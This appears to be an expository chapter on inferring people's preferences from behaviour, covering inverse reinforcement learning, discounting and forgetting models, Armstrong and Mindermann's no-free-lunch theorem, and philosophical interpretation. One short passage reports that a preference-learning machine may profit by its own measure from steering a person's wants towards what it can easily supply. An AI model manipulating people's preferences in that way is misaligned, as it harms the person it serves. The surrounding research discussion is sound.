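Their full model describes an agent by five things: beliefs p(s), rewards *U*, a type *Y* (naive, sophisticated or not discounting at all), a discount rate *k*, and a noise level α, which plays the part of β. The agent still follows the Boltzmann rule, but applies it to an expected utility that includes the discounting:

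EU(s, a, d) = U(s, a)/(1 + kd) + E[ EU(s′, a′, d + 1) ]

Here *d* is the delay from the present, and s′ and a′ are the next state and action. The agent averages over the states she thinks possible. The two discounting types differ only in how they predict a′. A naive agent predicts it with the delay set to *d* + 1, as if her later self would still discount from today. A sophisticated agent sets the delay to zero, as it will be when she makes that choice. The program starts with uniform priors and uses Bayes' rule to find the probability of each combination of the five.

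In effect, the model's parameters are a list of excuses, fixed in advance, for why a choice might not show what the person wanted. "She didn't know" is a setting of p(s), "she was tempted" is a setting of *Y* and *k*, and "she slipped" is a setting of α. More noise makes every choice weaker evidence of desire, whereas a false belief makes a choice evidence that the person wanted what they thought they were choosing. So this model can reproduce the last row of Sam's table, which the Boltzmann rule alone cannot. The effect of false beliefs also matters when people rate an AI system whose behaviour they misunderstand.

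Temptation has a different effect. Suppose each of the woman's ten cigarettes gives her 6 at once and takes away 10 the next day, a net loss of 4. With *k* = 1, a cigarette is worth 6 − 10/2 = 1 at the moment her friend offers it, and with β = 1 she smokes on 73 per cent of evenings. Someone who simply prefers smoking by 1 smokes just as often. Seeing her smoke ten cigarettes therefore carries no weight in deciding between these two hypotheses, whereas under the plain rule it had a weight of 10 against her wanting to abstain. To tell the two apart, the observer needs evidence like Beth's detour, such as seeing the woman cross the road to avoid her friend.

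Steinhardt and Evans compared a general explanation of error, noise, with a more specific one, hyperbolic discounting, in a simulated case of procrastination. A person had nine days to do a tedious task and did it on the last. After she had waited six days, a model that allowed only for noise assigned a very high probability to her not caring about the task. Once she did it, the model attributed the whole sequence to noise, and its estimate of how much she cared returned to roughly where it had started. A model that also allowed for hyperbolic discounting never assigned a high probability to her not caring.

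Even an observer who knows exactly how a person discounts may not be able to tell what they want. Skalse and Abate prove that, in nearly every environment where episodes have a limited length, a hyperbolic discounter's behaviour fits several reward functions under which different actions are best for an exponential discounter. In the gym example, the naive customer's behaviour would also fit someone who gains 1 from owning a membership, loses 1 by exercising and gets no benefit afterwards. At both decisions, the discounted values of the options differ by the same amount for the two customers, so the Boltzmann rule gives the same probabilities. Without discounting, though, the first customer should exercise and the second should go home.

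Evans and colleagues assume that the undiscounted reward is the real preference. Someone who thinks that Alice knows her own mind best when she is standing at the door of the doughnut shop could accept every number in their model and still reject its conclusion. Behaviour alone cannot settle the dispute, because separating errors from wants requires further assumptions.

A person may also not yet know what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* considers a film viewer who tries several genres before finding that she enjoys thrillers most. One of the paper's two models assumes only that her average loss from not choosing the best option shrinks towards zero. An observer can then do well by guessing that her latest choice is her favourite. But the paper proves that no method can guarantee an accurate estimate of how much she likes each option, however long the observer watches.

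### Wants that rest on other wants

A choice can mislead an observer even when the person's beliefs are true and they make no mistake. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, the philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx (2025) gives the example of Miriam, who gets vaccinated against flu because she wants to avoid it and believes that the vaccine will help. An IRL program might infer that she finds being vaccinated rewarding. This would misrepresent her psychology and miss the more basic want, which explains a good deal else that she might do.

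His formula for the value of an outcome *o* separates the two sources of value:

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, xᵢ)

The first term, r(o), is the value of *o* for its own sake. The sum covers the other outcomes *x* that *o* affects, and the impact on each is the difference that *o* makes to its expected value:

Impact(o, x) = [ V(x)P(x | o) + V(¬x)P(¬x | o) ] − [ V(x)P(x | ¬o) + V(¬x)P(¬x | ¬o) ]

Here ¬ means "not", and the probabilities are the person's own. De Font-Reaulx adds that a full version would use the probability of *x* if someone were to bring *o* about, to exclude mere correlations.

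Suppose, with invented numbers, that having flu is worth −100 to Miriam and not having it is worth 0. She thinks vaccination cuts her risk from 10 per cent to 4 per cent, and she dislikes needles enough to make r(vaccinated) = −1. The impact is −4 − (−10) = 6, so being vaccinated is worth 6 − 1 = 5 to her, and she gets the vaccine despite disliking needles. If she believed she was already immune, the impact would be zero and she would not get vaccinated.

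Therefore, unless she believes the vaccine works, her choice is not evidence that she wants to avoid flu. If the observer learned that she thought the vaccine useless, he could no longer infer that desire from her choice, though she might still have it. He would need another explanation for the choice, perhaps that her employer requires the vaccine.

De Font-Reaulx's criticism applies to some uses of IRL more than others. Standard IRL already distinguishes an action's immediate reward from its long-run value, so a program whose states include catching flu could correctly assign the reward to staying well. But from a single choice to get vaccinated, it could just as easily assign the reward to the vaccination itself. A program whose states leave out flu cannot represent the correct reward.

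Connecting wants in this way also lets an observer predict attitudes that a person has never shown. De Font-Reaulx is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin would not want a scorpion in his bedroom, though he has never seen how the man behaves towards scorpions. He infers this from other things the cousin very probably wants, such as staying healthy.

He leaves open what an AI system should do about a desire that rests on a false belief, such as when a person smokes only because they wrongly think it hardly affects their health. As with the girl who asks for peanut butter, the choice is good evidence of the desire, but the inference from desire to value is doubtful.

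### Imperfect memory

Researchers have since added to the list of errors. Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2021), in *Inverse Decision Modeling*, set out a general framework in which an analyst decides which features of a decision-maker to fix and which to learn from behaviour. In their main example, people can update their beliefs in a biased way as well as start with false ones.

*More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) models forgetting. Its simulated user's memory of what it has seen decays over time. The user forms beliefs from what remains, using Bayes' rule, and then chooses by the Boltzmann rule based on those beliefs. Someone who looks for a phone in several unlikely places may be searching sensibly, given what they remember.

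Zhu and colleagues tested the model in a simulated T-shaped maze. An object in a room at the bottom shows which arm of the T holds the goal. At every step, each stored sighting of the object has a probability θ of being erased. With θ = 0, the user looks once and goes straight to the correct arm. At 0.4, it lingers to collect extra sightings, and at 0.7 it sometimes forgets on the way and goes back to check. With θ = 1, it doesn't look and picks an arm at random, just as a user who didn't care which arm it reached would.

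Zhu and colleagues use nested particle filtering to infer θ from a user's actions. The program keeps a set of candidate values for θ and, for each candidate, a set of simulated memories. After each action, it works out what each simulated memory would lead the user to believe and how probable the action would then be. Candidates that made the action probable gain weight. The program can do this while the user is still acting, whereas an exact calculation soon requires too much computation to be practical.

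After 100 steps, the average estimate was within 0.009 of the true θ, and 90 per cent of the initial error was gone by step 45. In one run with a true value of 0.4, the program took a while to distinguish 0.4 from 0.6, because different memories can lead to similar actions. Zhu and colleagues also trained a simulated assistant to use these estimates. It rarely interrupted users with good memories, reminded moderately forgetful users of what they had seen, and told the most forgetful users where to go, since they would have forgotten a reminder at once.

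All the users were simulated and forgot exactly as the program's model of memory specified, so the results show that the method works when that model is correct. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the model is probably too simple for realistic agents, and that both the user and the program are given the maze's rules in advance. The program is also given the user's goal, which is not in the bottom room, so it can interpret a trip back there as a memory check. Without the goal, it would also have to allow for the possibility that the user likes the room.

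### Errors that are not on the list

A model with no parameter for a person's mistake has to explain the resulting behaviour with its other parameters, including desire. Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who walks to a café that has already closed. A program that assumes the person knows everything relevant would infer that they wanted something else, such as a walk. Similarly, if a model doesn't account for forgetting, someone who keeps forgetting their passwords might seem to want to reset them.

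Evans and colleagues' model can handle the closed café because it allows for false beliefs, but it has no parameter for forgetting. Zhu and colleagues' model does, but it applies the same forgetting rate to every sighting, while people forget some passwords and remember others. Adding more types of error to a model also has a drawback, because each one gives the observer another way to reconcile the same behaviour with different desires.

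An observer using one of these models may also attribute a choice to the wrong cause. Suppose the woman accepts a cigarette every evening because she doesn't want to offend her friend. She knows what she is being offered, feels no temptation and has forgotten nothing. An observer using any of these models would have to conclude that she wants to smoke, that she can't resist, or that she is choosing more or less at random.

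## The no-free-lunch theorem: behaviour alone does not separate wants from errors

Each model in the previous section can explain only the errors that its designers thought of. A more ambitious program would learn both what a person wants and how they go wrong from behaviour, without a list of possible errors. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that no amount of behaviour is enough to determine both. They call this a no-free-lunch result, after a family of theorems showing that no search method beats all others without assumptions about the problem.

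### Three kinds of ambiguity

An observer can fail to identify a person's reward function even when the person makes no mistakes. In the mildest case, the possible reward functions differ only in their units. For example, doubling the driver's penalties leaves her best route unchanged. Adding the same number to every reward also leaves the best policy unchanged if every course of action lasts equally long. Otherwise, adding two points a minute to the driver's reward function would reward her for staying on the road. Armstrong and Mindermann regard this ambiguity as harmless because it preserves the order of the person's preferences.

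It is more serious when two reward functions differ in ways that only another environment would bring out. The standard example is potential shaping, which Rawat and Rust trace to a 1999 paper by Ng and colleagues. Choose any function *h* that gives each state a number, called its potential, and define a new reward function:

R_h(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ h(s′) P(s′ | s, a) − h(s)

The sum is over the possible next states s′. A person gains a state's potential on entering it and loses it on leaving, and discounting makes the two amounts cancel. Over a whole course of action, this leaves only −h(s₀), which depends on where the person started. Every policy's total therefore changes by the same amount, so the best policy doesn't change.

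Miriam's case shows how misleading a shaped reward can be. She gets vaccinated because she wants to avoid flu. In the invented numbers used earlier, the injection has a reward of −1, flu has a reward of −100, and the vaccine cuts her risk of flu from 10 per cent to 4 per cent. We ignore discounting and set *h* to −10 before she decides and also if she goes without the vaccine, −4 once she is vaccinated, −100 when she has flu, and 0 when the season ends with her well.

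| | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Getting vaccinated | −1 | 5 |
| Going without | 0 | 0 |
| Having flu | −100 | 0 |

Vaccination comes out ahead by 5 overall in both columns. No record of Miriam's choices at these odds can show whether she fears flu, or enjoys injections and doesn't mind flu at all. If she learned that a new strain had made the vaccine useless, she would stop getting it in the first case and carry on in the second.

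*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states the general result for a person who chooses by a version of the Boltzmann rule. If the observer knows how the world responds to each action and how the person discounts the future, behaviour determines the reward function only up to a potential.

Rawat and Rust point out that an observer can always find a reward function that fits perfectly, by setting the reward for each action to the logarithm of its probability. This method would fit even the behaviour of a coin. With β = 1, Miriam gets vaccinated 99.3 per cent of the time, so the method gives rewards of −0.007 for vaccination and −5.007 for going without, again a difference of 5.

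Watching the person in other environments can remove this ambiguity. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that two environments are enough to determine the reward up to a constant, if actions have sufficiently different effects in each. They also describe an experiment with a simulated four-legged ant. One method learned a reward that included facts about how the ant's body worked, and the ant failed completely when researchers disabled two of its legs. The ant developed a new crawling gait under a method that learns the potential separately from the reward.

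So far the observer has known how the person turns wants into choices. Armstrong and Mindermann add an ambiguity that arises when the observer does not know this, and observing the person's choices in more environments may not remove it.

### The theorem and its proof

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows the environment and the person's complete policy π, including what the person would do in situations that never arise. The observer can therefore predict every choice and would learn nothing more by watching. For simplicity, they also assume that the policy picks one action in each state and that rewards lie between −1 and 1.

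A planner *p* is any function that takes a reward function and returns a policy. It represents how the person's wants lead to actions, including the effects of biases, false beliefs and forgetting. A planner *p* and a reward function *R* are compatible with the person's policy π if p(R) = π. The observer has to find the right compatible pair.

Theorem 1 has two parts:

- For every policy π and every reward function *R*, there is a planner *p* such that p(R) = π.
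- For every planner *p* and every policy π that *p* can produce, there is a reward function *R* such that p(R) = π.

To prove the first part, let *p* be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. Then p(R) = π for every *R*. The second part is true by definition, since a planner can produce π only if it returns π for some reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann call the proof trivial.

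Even complete knowledge of a person's policy π does not rule out any reward function. It rules out only planners that cannot produce π under any reward function. Observing the person in a new environment extends π, but a constant planner, which outputs the same policy whatever the reward function, can produce the extended policy too.

In terms of evidence, the likelihood of a policy given a reward function is

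P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) P(p)

where the sum runs over planners. This number doesn't exist until someone supplies *P(p)*, the prior probability of each planner. Suppose an observer sees a man take crisps instead of fruit. He is 90 per cent sure that the man takes whatever he prefers, and gives the other 10 per cent to the man always taking what he likes less. The crisps then have a weight of log 9, or 2.2, in favour of the man preferring them. With even odds on the two planners, the weight is zero. A further year of crisps would add nothing in either case, because a man who always takes what he likes less would have produced the same year. This is the problem of Sam's jar again, with the whole of a person's psychology in place of one mistaken label.

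### Five accounts of one man's snacks

Suppose that Tom's office puts out crisps and fruit twice a day. He takes fruit in the morning and crisps in the afternoon, when he is tired. Most people who know him would say he prefers fruit but gives in to salt when he is tired. The table compares this account with four others. Three of them are what Armstrong and Mindermann call degenerate pairs, which anyone can build from the policy without knowing anything about Tom.

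| Account | Reward for fruit and crisps, morning | Reward for fruit and crisps, afternoon | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| The account his friends would give | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 | Takes the better food when rested and the saltier food when tired |
| Indifferent | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | Takes fruit in the morning and crisps in the afternoon, whatever the rewards |
| Greedy | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 | Takes the food with the higher reward |
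| Anti-greedy | −1 and 0 | 0 and −1 | Takes the food with the lower reward |
| Negated | −1 and 0 | −1 and 0 | Takes the worse food when rested and the saltier food when tired |

In the indifferent account, Tom wants nothing and snacks by reflex. In the greedy account, he wants exactly what he takes and never makes a mistake, roughly as in the theory of revealed preference. In the anti-greedy account, he always does the worst thing he can.

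A general method turns his friends' account into the negated one. For any planner *p*, define −p as the planner that reverses the sign of every reward and then acts as *p* would, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Applying −p to −R reverses the signs twice, which gives p(R) again. Negated Tom prefers crisps but tries to choose the food he likes less. He succeeds in the morning, but in the afternoon his weakness for salt leads him to choose crisps by accident.

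All five accounts make the same predictions about which snacks Tom will choose each day. But a machine that stocked the office according to his wants would buy fruit under the first account and crisps under the last, and could buy anything under the one in which he is indifferent.

### Half of the worst regret

Could a machine play safe by choosing a policy that does tolerably well whatever Tom wants? Armstrong and Mindermann use a result by Everitt and colleagues to show that its protection would be limited. Regret here is an amount and not a share, the best achievable value minus the policy's own:

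Reg(π, R) = V*_R − V_R(π)

Whatever policy the machine follows, its regret under some reward function is at least half the largest regret possible for any policy under any reward function.

Comparing any reward function *R* with its negative, −*R*, shows why. The best outcome under one is the worst under the other, so a policy's regrets under *R* and −*R* add up to the full difference between the best and worst outcomes. At least one of the two regrets must therefore be at least half that difference. For a single snack with rewards of 1 and −1, the maximum regret is 2. A machine that tosses a coin between fruit and crisps hedges as well as possible, but its expected regret is still 1, half the maximum, whichever snack Tom prefers.

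The bound describes the worst case and does not measure how likely the machine is to do badly. An observer with a sensible prior over planners could expect to do much better, but Tom's behaviour does not provide that prior.

### A preference for short descriptions

Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations, does not let an observer separate wants from errors using behaviour alone. Scientists often rely on this preference when many explanations fit the same data. For example, infinitely many curves pass through any set of points on a graph, and people draw the simple one.

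They measure something's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of it. A simplicity prior gives more probability to shorter programs, typically halving the probability with each extra bit.

The shortest program for any pair compatible with Tom's policy becomes a program for the policy itself if we add an instruction to apply the planner to the reward function. A few more symbols turn the policy into any of the degenerate pairs. For the indifferent pair, the program ignores the reward and returns the policy. For the greedy pair, it gives a reward of 1 to whatever the policy would do and 0 to everything else, then picks the action with the highest reward. The anti-greedy pair adds two minus signs to the greedy one. So all three are within a few symbols of the simplest compatible pair. By the same reasoning, the negated account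 is about as complex as the account Tom's friends would give.

These two results depend on the programming language, because a program's length varies with the language it is written in. Someone could invent a language in which a single character stands for the correct account of Tom and every other account takes pages. Complexities in two languages differ by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore assume a reasonable language, meaning one in which the operations just described add no more than *c* bits, for some *c* that seems intuitively small. Which languages are reasonable in general is an open problem, but the assumption is fairly mild because the operations are easy to write in any ordinary programming language.

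Their conclusion that a simplicity prior would favour the degenerate accounts also requires the account we would endorse to be substantially more complex than those accounts. They state this as Conjecture 9 but do not prove it, and they describe the case for it as mostly qualitative.

Part of the argument is that human bias is complicated. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account of those people would have to include the size of the effect and why it seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also differ in what they count as a bias. Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour differently, people disagree about which choices in a gambling puzzle are rational, and some change their minds after hearing an argument. An account of someone's wants and biases would therefore depend on who gave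 it, and so contain information that is not in that person's policy. Finally, philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to infer wants from behaviour and have not found one.

### Could the right account also be the shortest?

None of this shows that the right account is more complex than the policy. Tom's policy is enormously complex, because it covers everything he would do in any situation. The shortest way to write it down may be to describe what he wants and how he errs, and have a program compute the rest. The degenerate pairs contain the policy, so they would then also contain the right account and be slightly longer than it. Nothing that Armstrong and Mindermann prove rules this out.

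Their argument from extra information does not rule it out either. A short program can contain information that its output lacks. For example, the rule "double the last number" is much shorter than a long list of its results, and it also specifies what the list would have been with a different starting number.

The argument may also prove too much, because a similar argument would show that simplicity is useless in physics, which few people believe. Physicists explain events by laws together with initial conditions. One could instead treat the whole history of the universe as an initial condition and have no laws, or have a single law that this history happens. Both descriptions are easy to build from the history, just as the degenerate pairs are easy to build from the policy.

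Armstrong and Mindermann mention a feature of the degenerate pairs that provides a reasonable reply to the first objection. A full account of Tom determines how far each of his choices falls short of the best one. Under the degenerate pairs, the shortfall is zero everywhere or the same at every step, so describing it takes almost no space. For a real person, it would vary from one situation to the next. Unless some short recipe computes these shortfalls from the policy, an account that includes them must be longer than the degenerate ones. Nobody has found such a recipe, which is some, but not strong, evidence that none exists.

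The comparison with physics is imperfect too. Anyone who only wants to predict Tom's snacks can use a degenerate pair without loss, just as a complete list of events would be enough for anyone who only wanted to know what happens. But a machine meant to serve Tom better than he serves himself needs his reward function separately from his planner. A physicist can test a law by starting from many different conditions, whereas nobody can give Tom new desires without changing anything else about him.

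The proof is also weaker than it may appear for the negated account. If the two minus signs add ten bits in all, a prior that halves with each bit makes the negated account about a thousand times less probable than the original, a difference of 6.9 in natural log odds. That would be plenty to decide between them, but only if the original is shorter, and the proof does not show which is shorter.

Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Penalising slow programs as well as long ones does not exclude the indifferent pair, which runs about as fast as the policy does. Limiting only the complexity of the reward function does not exclude it either, because its reward is as simple as possible, and limiting only the complexity of the planner does not exclude the greedy pair. Requiring the reward function and planner to be equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but it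 would still allow a mixture in which Tom acts by reflex in the morning and gets exactly what he wants in the afternoon. The simplicity result is therefore a strong reason not to rely on Occam's razor here, but it does not prove that the razor fails.

### Would a few obvious constraints be enough?

Armstrong also published an informal version of the argument online, and a reader objected that common sense rules out the absurd accounts. That morning the reader had used a kitchen knife to make a sandwich, when he could have stabbed himself. He argued that an account on which he wanted to stab himself, or didn't care either way, is plainly wrong, and that a modest set of such examples might exclude most of the harmful reward functions.

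Armstrong agreed with the reader that any particular account is easy to exclude, but replied that a vast number of others remain, many of them simpler than the right one. Someone who keeps adding constraints until only the right account is left has in effect written it by hand. The reader thought that a program could generalise from a reasonable number of examples, but Armstrong wanted to see the constraints written out before he would believe it. They did not resolve this disagreement. The theorem does not resolve it either, because it applies only when there are no constraints, and both agreed that some are necessary. Armstrong and Mindermann call these constraints normative assumptions, and argue that people must share some of them, because people often agree about what others want and where they go wrong.

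The same reader questioned whether any account is true. If nothing in Tom's head corresponds to a planner and a reward function, some ways of dividing up his behaviour may be useful, but none is correct. The observer would then be looking for a useful division, which would be no easier to find. He would need a standard of usefulness, and the reader conceded that this requires many assumptions of its own.

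### The policy and the mechanism behind it

Two people can have the same policy even if their minds work quite differently. In Theorem 1, a planner is only a function from rewards to policies, so the theorem does not cover what an observer could learn by examining how a person's mind works.

In his informal version of the theorem, Armstrong argues that looking inside an agent would not reveal what it wants. He imagines an agent with two buttons it can press and a third that only an outsider can press. The agent's entire program is to press the first button until the outsider presses the third, then switch to the second, and switch back if the outsider presses the third again. The agent might want to press the first button, in which case the outsider's intervention resembles forced brain surgery. It might want to press the second, in which case the intervention frees it from a tiresome obligation.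 Or the intervention might change what it enjoys. Knowing the program does not favour any of these interpretations.

The same ambiguity arises when a machine influences the person it is learning from. Suppose an advertisement makes Tom buy more crisps. Perhaps he is rational and now wants more crisps, or perhaps his wants are unchanged and the advertisement has overridden his judgement. Armstrong and Mindermann show that a machine which gives even a small probability to the first explanation may do better, by its own measure, if it can steer Tom towards something easy to provide.

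However, the agent with the buttons has almost no internal structure, so it is a poor guide to people. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann give an example in which knowing the mechanism does help. A poker player holds a hand that only four tens would beat, and her opponent is betting confidently. She can call or fold, and she calls. She may want the money, or she may think from his manner that he has the tens and want to charm him by letting him win. For this hand, the reward functions for these two motives are exact negatives of each other.

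Now suppose we could read the program she runs. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above a half. The other estimates that chance from her opponent's behaviour and calls if it is below a half. Both versions call, but a player running the first wants to win and a player running the second wants to lose.

Armstrong and Mindermann add the condition that the variable labelled as her chance of winning actually represents that chance. Nothing in a brain is labelled, so an observer would need a way to tell which activity represents a prospect and which represents wanting it. That is still an assumption, but neuroscience could make it more or less plausible, whereas further records of Tom's snacks could not. Simplicity also looks more promising here, because evidence about the brain bears on the process that actually produces a policy, which may have nothing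 in common with the shortest program for that policy.

### The economists' version

Economists had reached a related result well before 2018, from stronger assumptions. As Rawat and Rust explain, these economists assume that people choose optimally given what they want, what they believe about the effects of their actions, and how much they discount the future. Even under that assumption, behaviour does not identify all three together without further restrictions.

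By Rawat and Rust's rough count, a problem with |S| states and |A| actions has 1 + |S|(|A| − 1) + |S|²|A| unknowns, which cover the discount factor, the rewards and the beliefs. The policy supplies only |S|(|A| − 1) numbers. With ten states and three actions, the observer must infer 321 unknowns from 20 numbers.

Suppose Tom thinks crisps taste better than fruit by 2 units, and weighs this against the later benefit of fruit to his health. He calculates that benefit by multiplying how much he cares about his health, how likely he thinks fruit is to improve it, and his discount factor. If he cares very little (1), is certain that fruit works (1) and doesn't discount (1), the product is 1 and he takes the crisps. The product is also 1 if he cares a great deal (10) but thinks fruit has only a one-in-ten chance of doing any good, or if he cares a great deal and is certain about fruit but discounts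 the benefit to a tenth of its value. All three versions of Tom choose crisps with the same probability, and none of them makes a mistake in carrying out his plans.

Armstrong and Mindermann's planner combines beliefs, patience and errors, and they place no limits on it. The economists allow only planners that are optimal for some set of beliefs and some discount factor. The ambiguity survives even this restriction, but the restriction makes new evidence useful, because a rational person with fixed beliefs can respond to a change of circumstances only in certain ways. For instance, Rawat and Rust cite work showing that observing experts with different planning horizons can identify both their rewards and their discount factors.

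Economists usually get a unique answer by assuming part of it. They may assume that people's beliefs match the true probabilities, fix the discount factor in advance, and treat the reward for one "anchor" action in each state as known. A mistaken anchor does not worsen the model's fit to the choices. An economist who set Miriam's reward for having flu to zero would recover the shaped reward function in the earlier table, predict her choices perfectly, and wrongly conclude that she likes injections.

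Sometimes the reward can reasonably be taken as known. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players that assumed a server wants to win the game, then used the choice of where to serve to infer what the players believed about their chances. IRL usually works the other way, assuming beliefs and inferring wants.

Not knowing how much effort a person must make to gather information causes the same difficulty as not knowing their beliefs. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) considers people who make this effort before they choose. If the observer knows neither what they want nor how much effort the information takes, arbitrary combinations of the two can fit their behaviour. A shopper who never reads the label on a packet of crisps may not care about salt, or may find reading labels tedious.

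Rawat and Rust, however, cite proofs that some predictions about behaviour in new circumstances are the same under every reward function that fits the data. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) extends this kind of analysis to an agent's model of the world, and works out which actions the agent might take in a changed environment given all the possibilities that its past behaviour does not rule out. It may therefore be possible to predict Tom's snacks without knowing what he wants.

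### Is this Hume's gap?

Armstrong and Mindermann describe their theorem as an instance of the is-ought problem. In 1739 David Hume observed that writers on morality slip from statements about what is to statements about what ought to be. Philosophers usually take his point to be that factual premises alone never entail a conclusion about what ought to be. In Armstrong and Mindermann's version, the "is" is a person's behaviour and the "ought" is the person's reward function.

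Whether the comparison holds depends on whether the reward function stands for a desire or a value. If it stands for a desire, "Tom wants fruit" and "Tom took crisps" are both factual claims. The gap between them is wide, but it is the ordinary gap between evidence and a hypothesis about something unobserved. If the reward function stands for a value, the gap is Hume's gap between "is" and "ought", which would remain even if an observer knew everything about Tom's desires, as in the case of the girl and the peanut butter.

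Evidence about how the poker player's mind works could show that she wants to lose, but it could not by itself show that she ought to get what she wants.

The comparison has some merit even when the reward represents a desire. Calling Tom's afternoon crisps a lapse implies that, given his wants, he should have chosen better, which appeals to a standard of rationality. An observer could avoid the word "lapse" by describing a liking for fruit and a pull towards salt as two causes of what Tom does, but would still have to decide which belongs in the reward function and which in the planner. Evans and colleagues faced the same decision when they treated Alice's undiscounted reward as her real preference. Facts about her mind may not be enough to settle it, and to the extent that they are not, it is fair to call the assumption normative.

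In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) applies Hume's point to every method that trains machines on human choices. A person may choose one option over another out of deep ethical commitment, whim, conformity or misunderstanding, or to influence what the machine does later. Spizzirri argues that more behavioural data cannot resolve this ambiguity, because what a person chose does not establish what they ought to choose.

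Spizzirri's examples do not support that conclusion. Whether someone acted on a whim or misunderstood the options is a factual question about their mind, and more data often helps to answer it. An observer could explain the options again, or repeat the question a month later. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that such tests rely on assumptions about how people respond to them, but these assumptions are about psychology. Spizzirri's stronger objection is that a model trained on people's rankings captures what they prefer, not what they ought to prefer. This objection applies even to a perfectly accurate model.

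He also considers the reply that an engineer could assume people have a utility function and use data only to estimate it. He thinks this only relocates the gap, because the assumption is itself an unstated normative commitment. He is right if the engineer then uses the estimated function as the standard for what a machine should do. If the engineer means only to describe how people choose, the assumption is a psychological hypothesis, and people's choices can be evidence against it.

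## Assumptions proposed to separate wants from errors

To separate a person's wants from their errors, an observer has to assume something that cannot be learned from behaviour. Philosophers of language reached a similar conclusion decades before Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, by asking how anyone could interpret a complete stranger.

### Radical interpretation

An observer who tries to infer both a planner and a reward function from one policy faces the same problem as someone interpreting an unknown language. The interpreter has to know what a speaker believes to work out what his sentence means, and has to know what it means to work out what he believes. Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas, in *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson*, attribute this observation to Davidson, an American philosopher. For example, if a man whose language nobody else speaks looks at a white wall and utters a sentence,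 he may have said correctly that the wall is white or wrongly that it is red.

Davidson's solution was to assume that the stranger is mostly right, so that the interpreter can keep the stranger's beliefs fixed while working out the meanings. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* divides this principle of charity into coherence, which means taking the stranger's beliefs to be largely consistent, and correspondence, which means taking the stranger to respond to the same features of the world as the interpreter would. Davidson thought that nobody could interpret a person without the principle.

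The philosopher David Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, extended the problem to desires. His interpreter knows every physical fact about a man called Karl, including what goes on inside his body and what he would do in other circumstances. The observer in the no-free-lunch theorem knows less, having a person's complete policy but not the mechanism behind it. Lewis asks what constraints would let the physical facts determine what Karl believes, wants and means.

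He proposes six assumptions, four of which concern language. Karl should generally try to speak truly, the rules of his language should be finite and fairly simple, what he is disposed to say should normally show what he believes, and his attitudes should be the same whether we describe them in his words or in ours. The other two assumptions contribute most to separating wants from errors.

One such assumption is Lewis's Rationalization Principle, under which a person's beliefs and desires should give them good reasons for what they do. Ideally, each action should have the highest expected utility of those open to them. This is close to Ng and Russell's assumption of optimal behaviour, but Lewis requires people to conform to his principles only more or less, and for the most part.

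The other is Lewis's version of charity, on which Karl should believe and desire what he ought to. Lewis quotes Davidson's hope of finding a stranger "consistent, a believer of truths, and a lover of the good", all by the interpreter's own standards. Lewis prefers to allow for Karl's different history, whereas a cruder version would give Karl our own beliefs and desires. The same method of learning from evidence should lead roughly to our beliefs given our evidence, and to Karl's given his. The same basic values should likewise produce roughly our desires given our beliefs, and Karl's given his. A man who thinks flu vaccines are useless can therefore share Miriam's basic values and still not want the injection. The match is only approximate because upbringing also affects values, including whether someone learns to like raw eel.

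In Bayesian terms, Rationalization narrows the prior over planners, while Charity narrows the prior over reward functions and over the beliefs a planner contains. The table applies both assumptions to Tom, who takes fruit in the morning and crisps in the afternoon.

| Account of Tom | Do his wants give him a reason for what he takes? | Could we share his wants in his place? |
|---|---|---|
| His friends' account | In the morning only | Yes |
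| Indifferent | No | No, since he wants nothing |
| Greedy | Always | Yes for snacks, but not for everything he does |
| Anti-greedy | Never | Yes for snacks, but not for everything he does |
| Negated | In the afternoon only | Yes for snacks, but not for everything he does |

The rationalization principle excludes the anti-greedy account. If the principle requires good reasons, it also excludes the indifferent account. The expected-utility version allows that account, because every option ties for best when a man wants nothing. The greedy account satisfies the principle perfectly, and better than the account Tom's friends would give does.

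Charity therefore has to exclude the greedy account. Tom's snacks are not enough to rule it out, since many people want something salty when they are tired. But the greedy account covers Tom's whole policy, so it also implies that he wants to mistype his password and to miss his train by a minute, each for its own sake. None of our shared basic values would produce those desires. The negated account fails for a similar reason, because it implies that Tom is trying to go hungry and arrive late.

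That still leaves a mixed account, on which Tom makes ordinary mistakes with trains and passwords but really prefers crisps in the afternoon. Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, suggests finding the scheme of interpretation that best fits people in general and then applying it to the individual. He draws an analogy with a faulty calculator, where an internal state that no longer does anything useful still counts as storing a certain number if the same state stores that number in other calculators of the same model. Likewise, an observer could call Tom's choice of crisps a lapse if the state he is in when he reaches for them usually works as a passing temptation in other people.

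Lewis holds that if two schemes tie for best, what the person wants is indeterminate wherever the schemes conflict. One way to describe such a person is to accept only what the schemes agree on. Tom would then prefer fruit in the morning, and there would be no fact about what he prefers in the afternoon.

### A saucer of mud

The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe argued in *Intention* (1957) that there are limits on what anyone can intelligibly want. She imagines a man who says he wants a saucer of mud and, when asked what it is for, replies that it isn't for anything and he just wants it. The listener will still look for some way in which the mud seems desirable to the man. If there is none, Anscombe thinks, we cannot understand him as wanting it. Her argument is associated with the thesis that people want things under the guise of the good.

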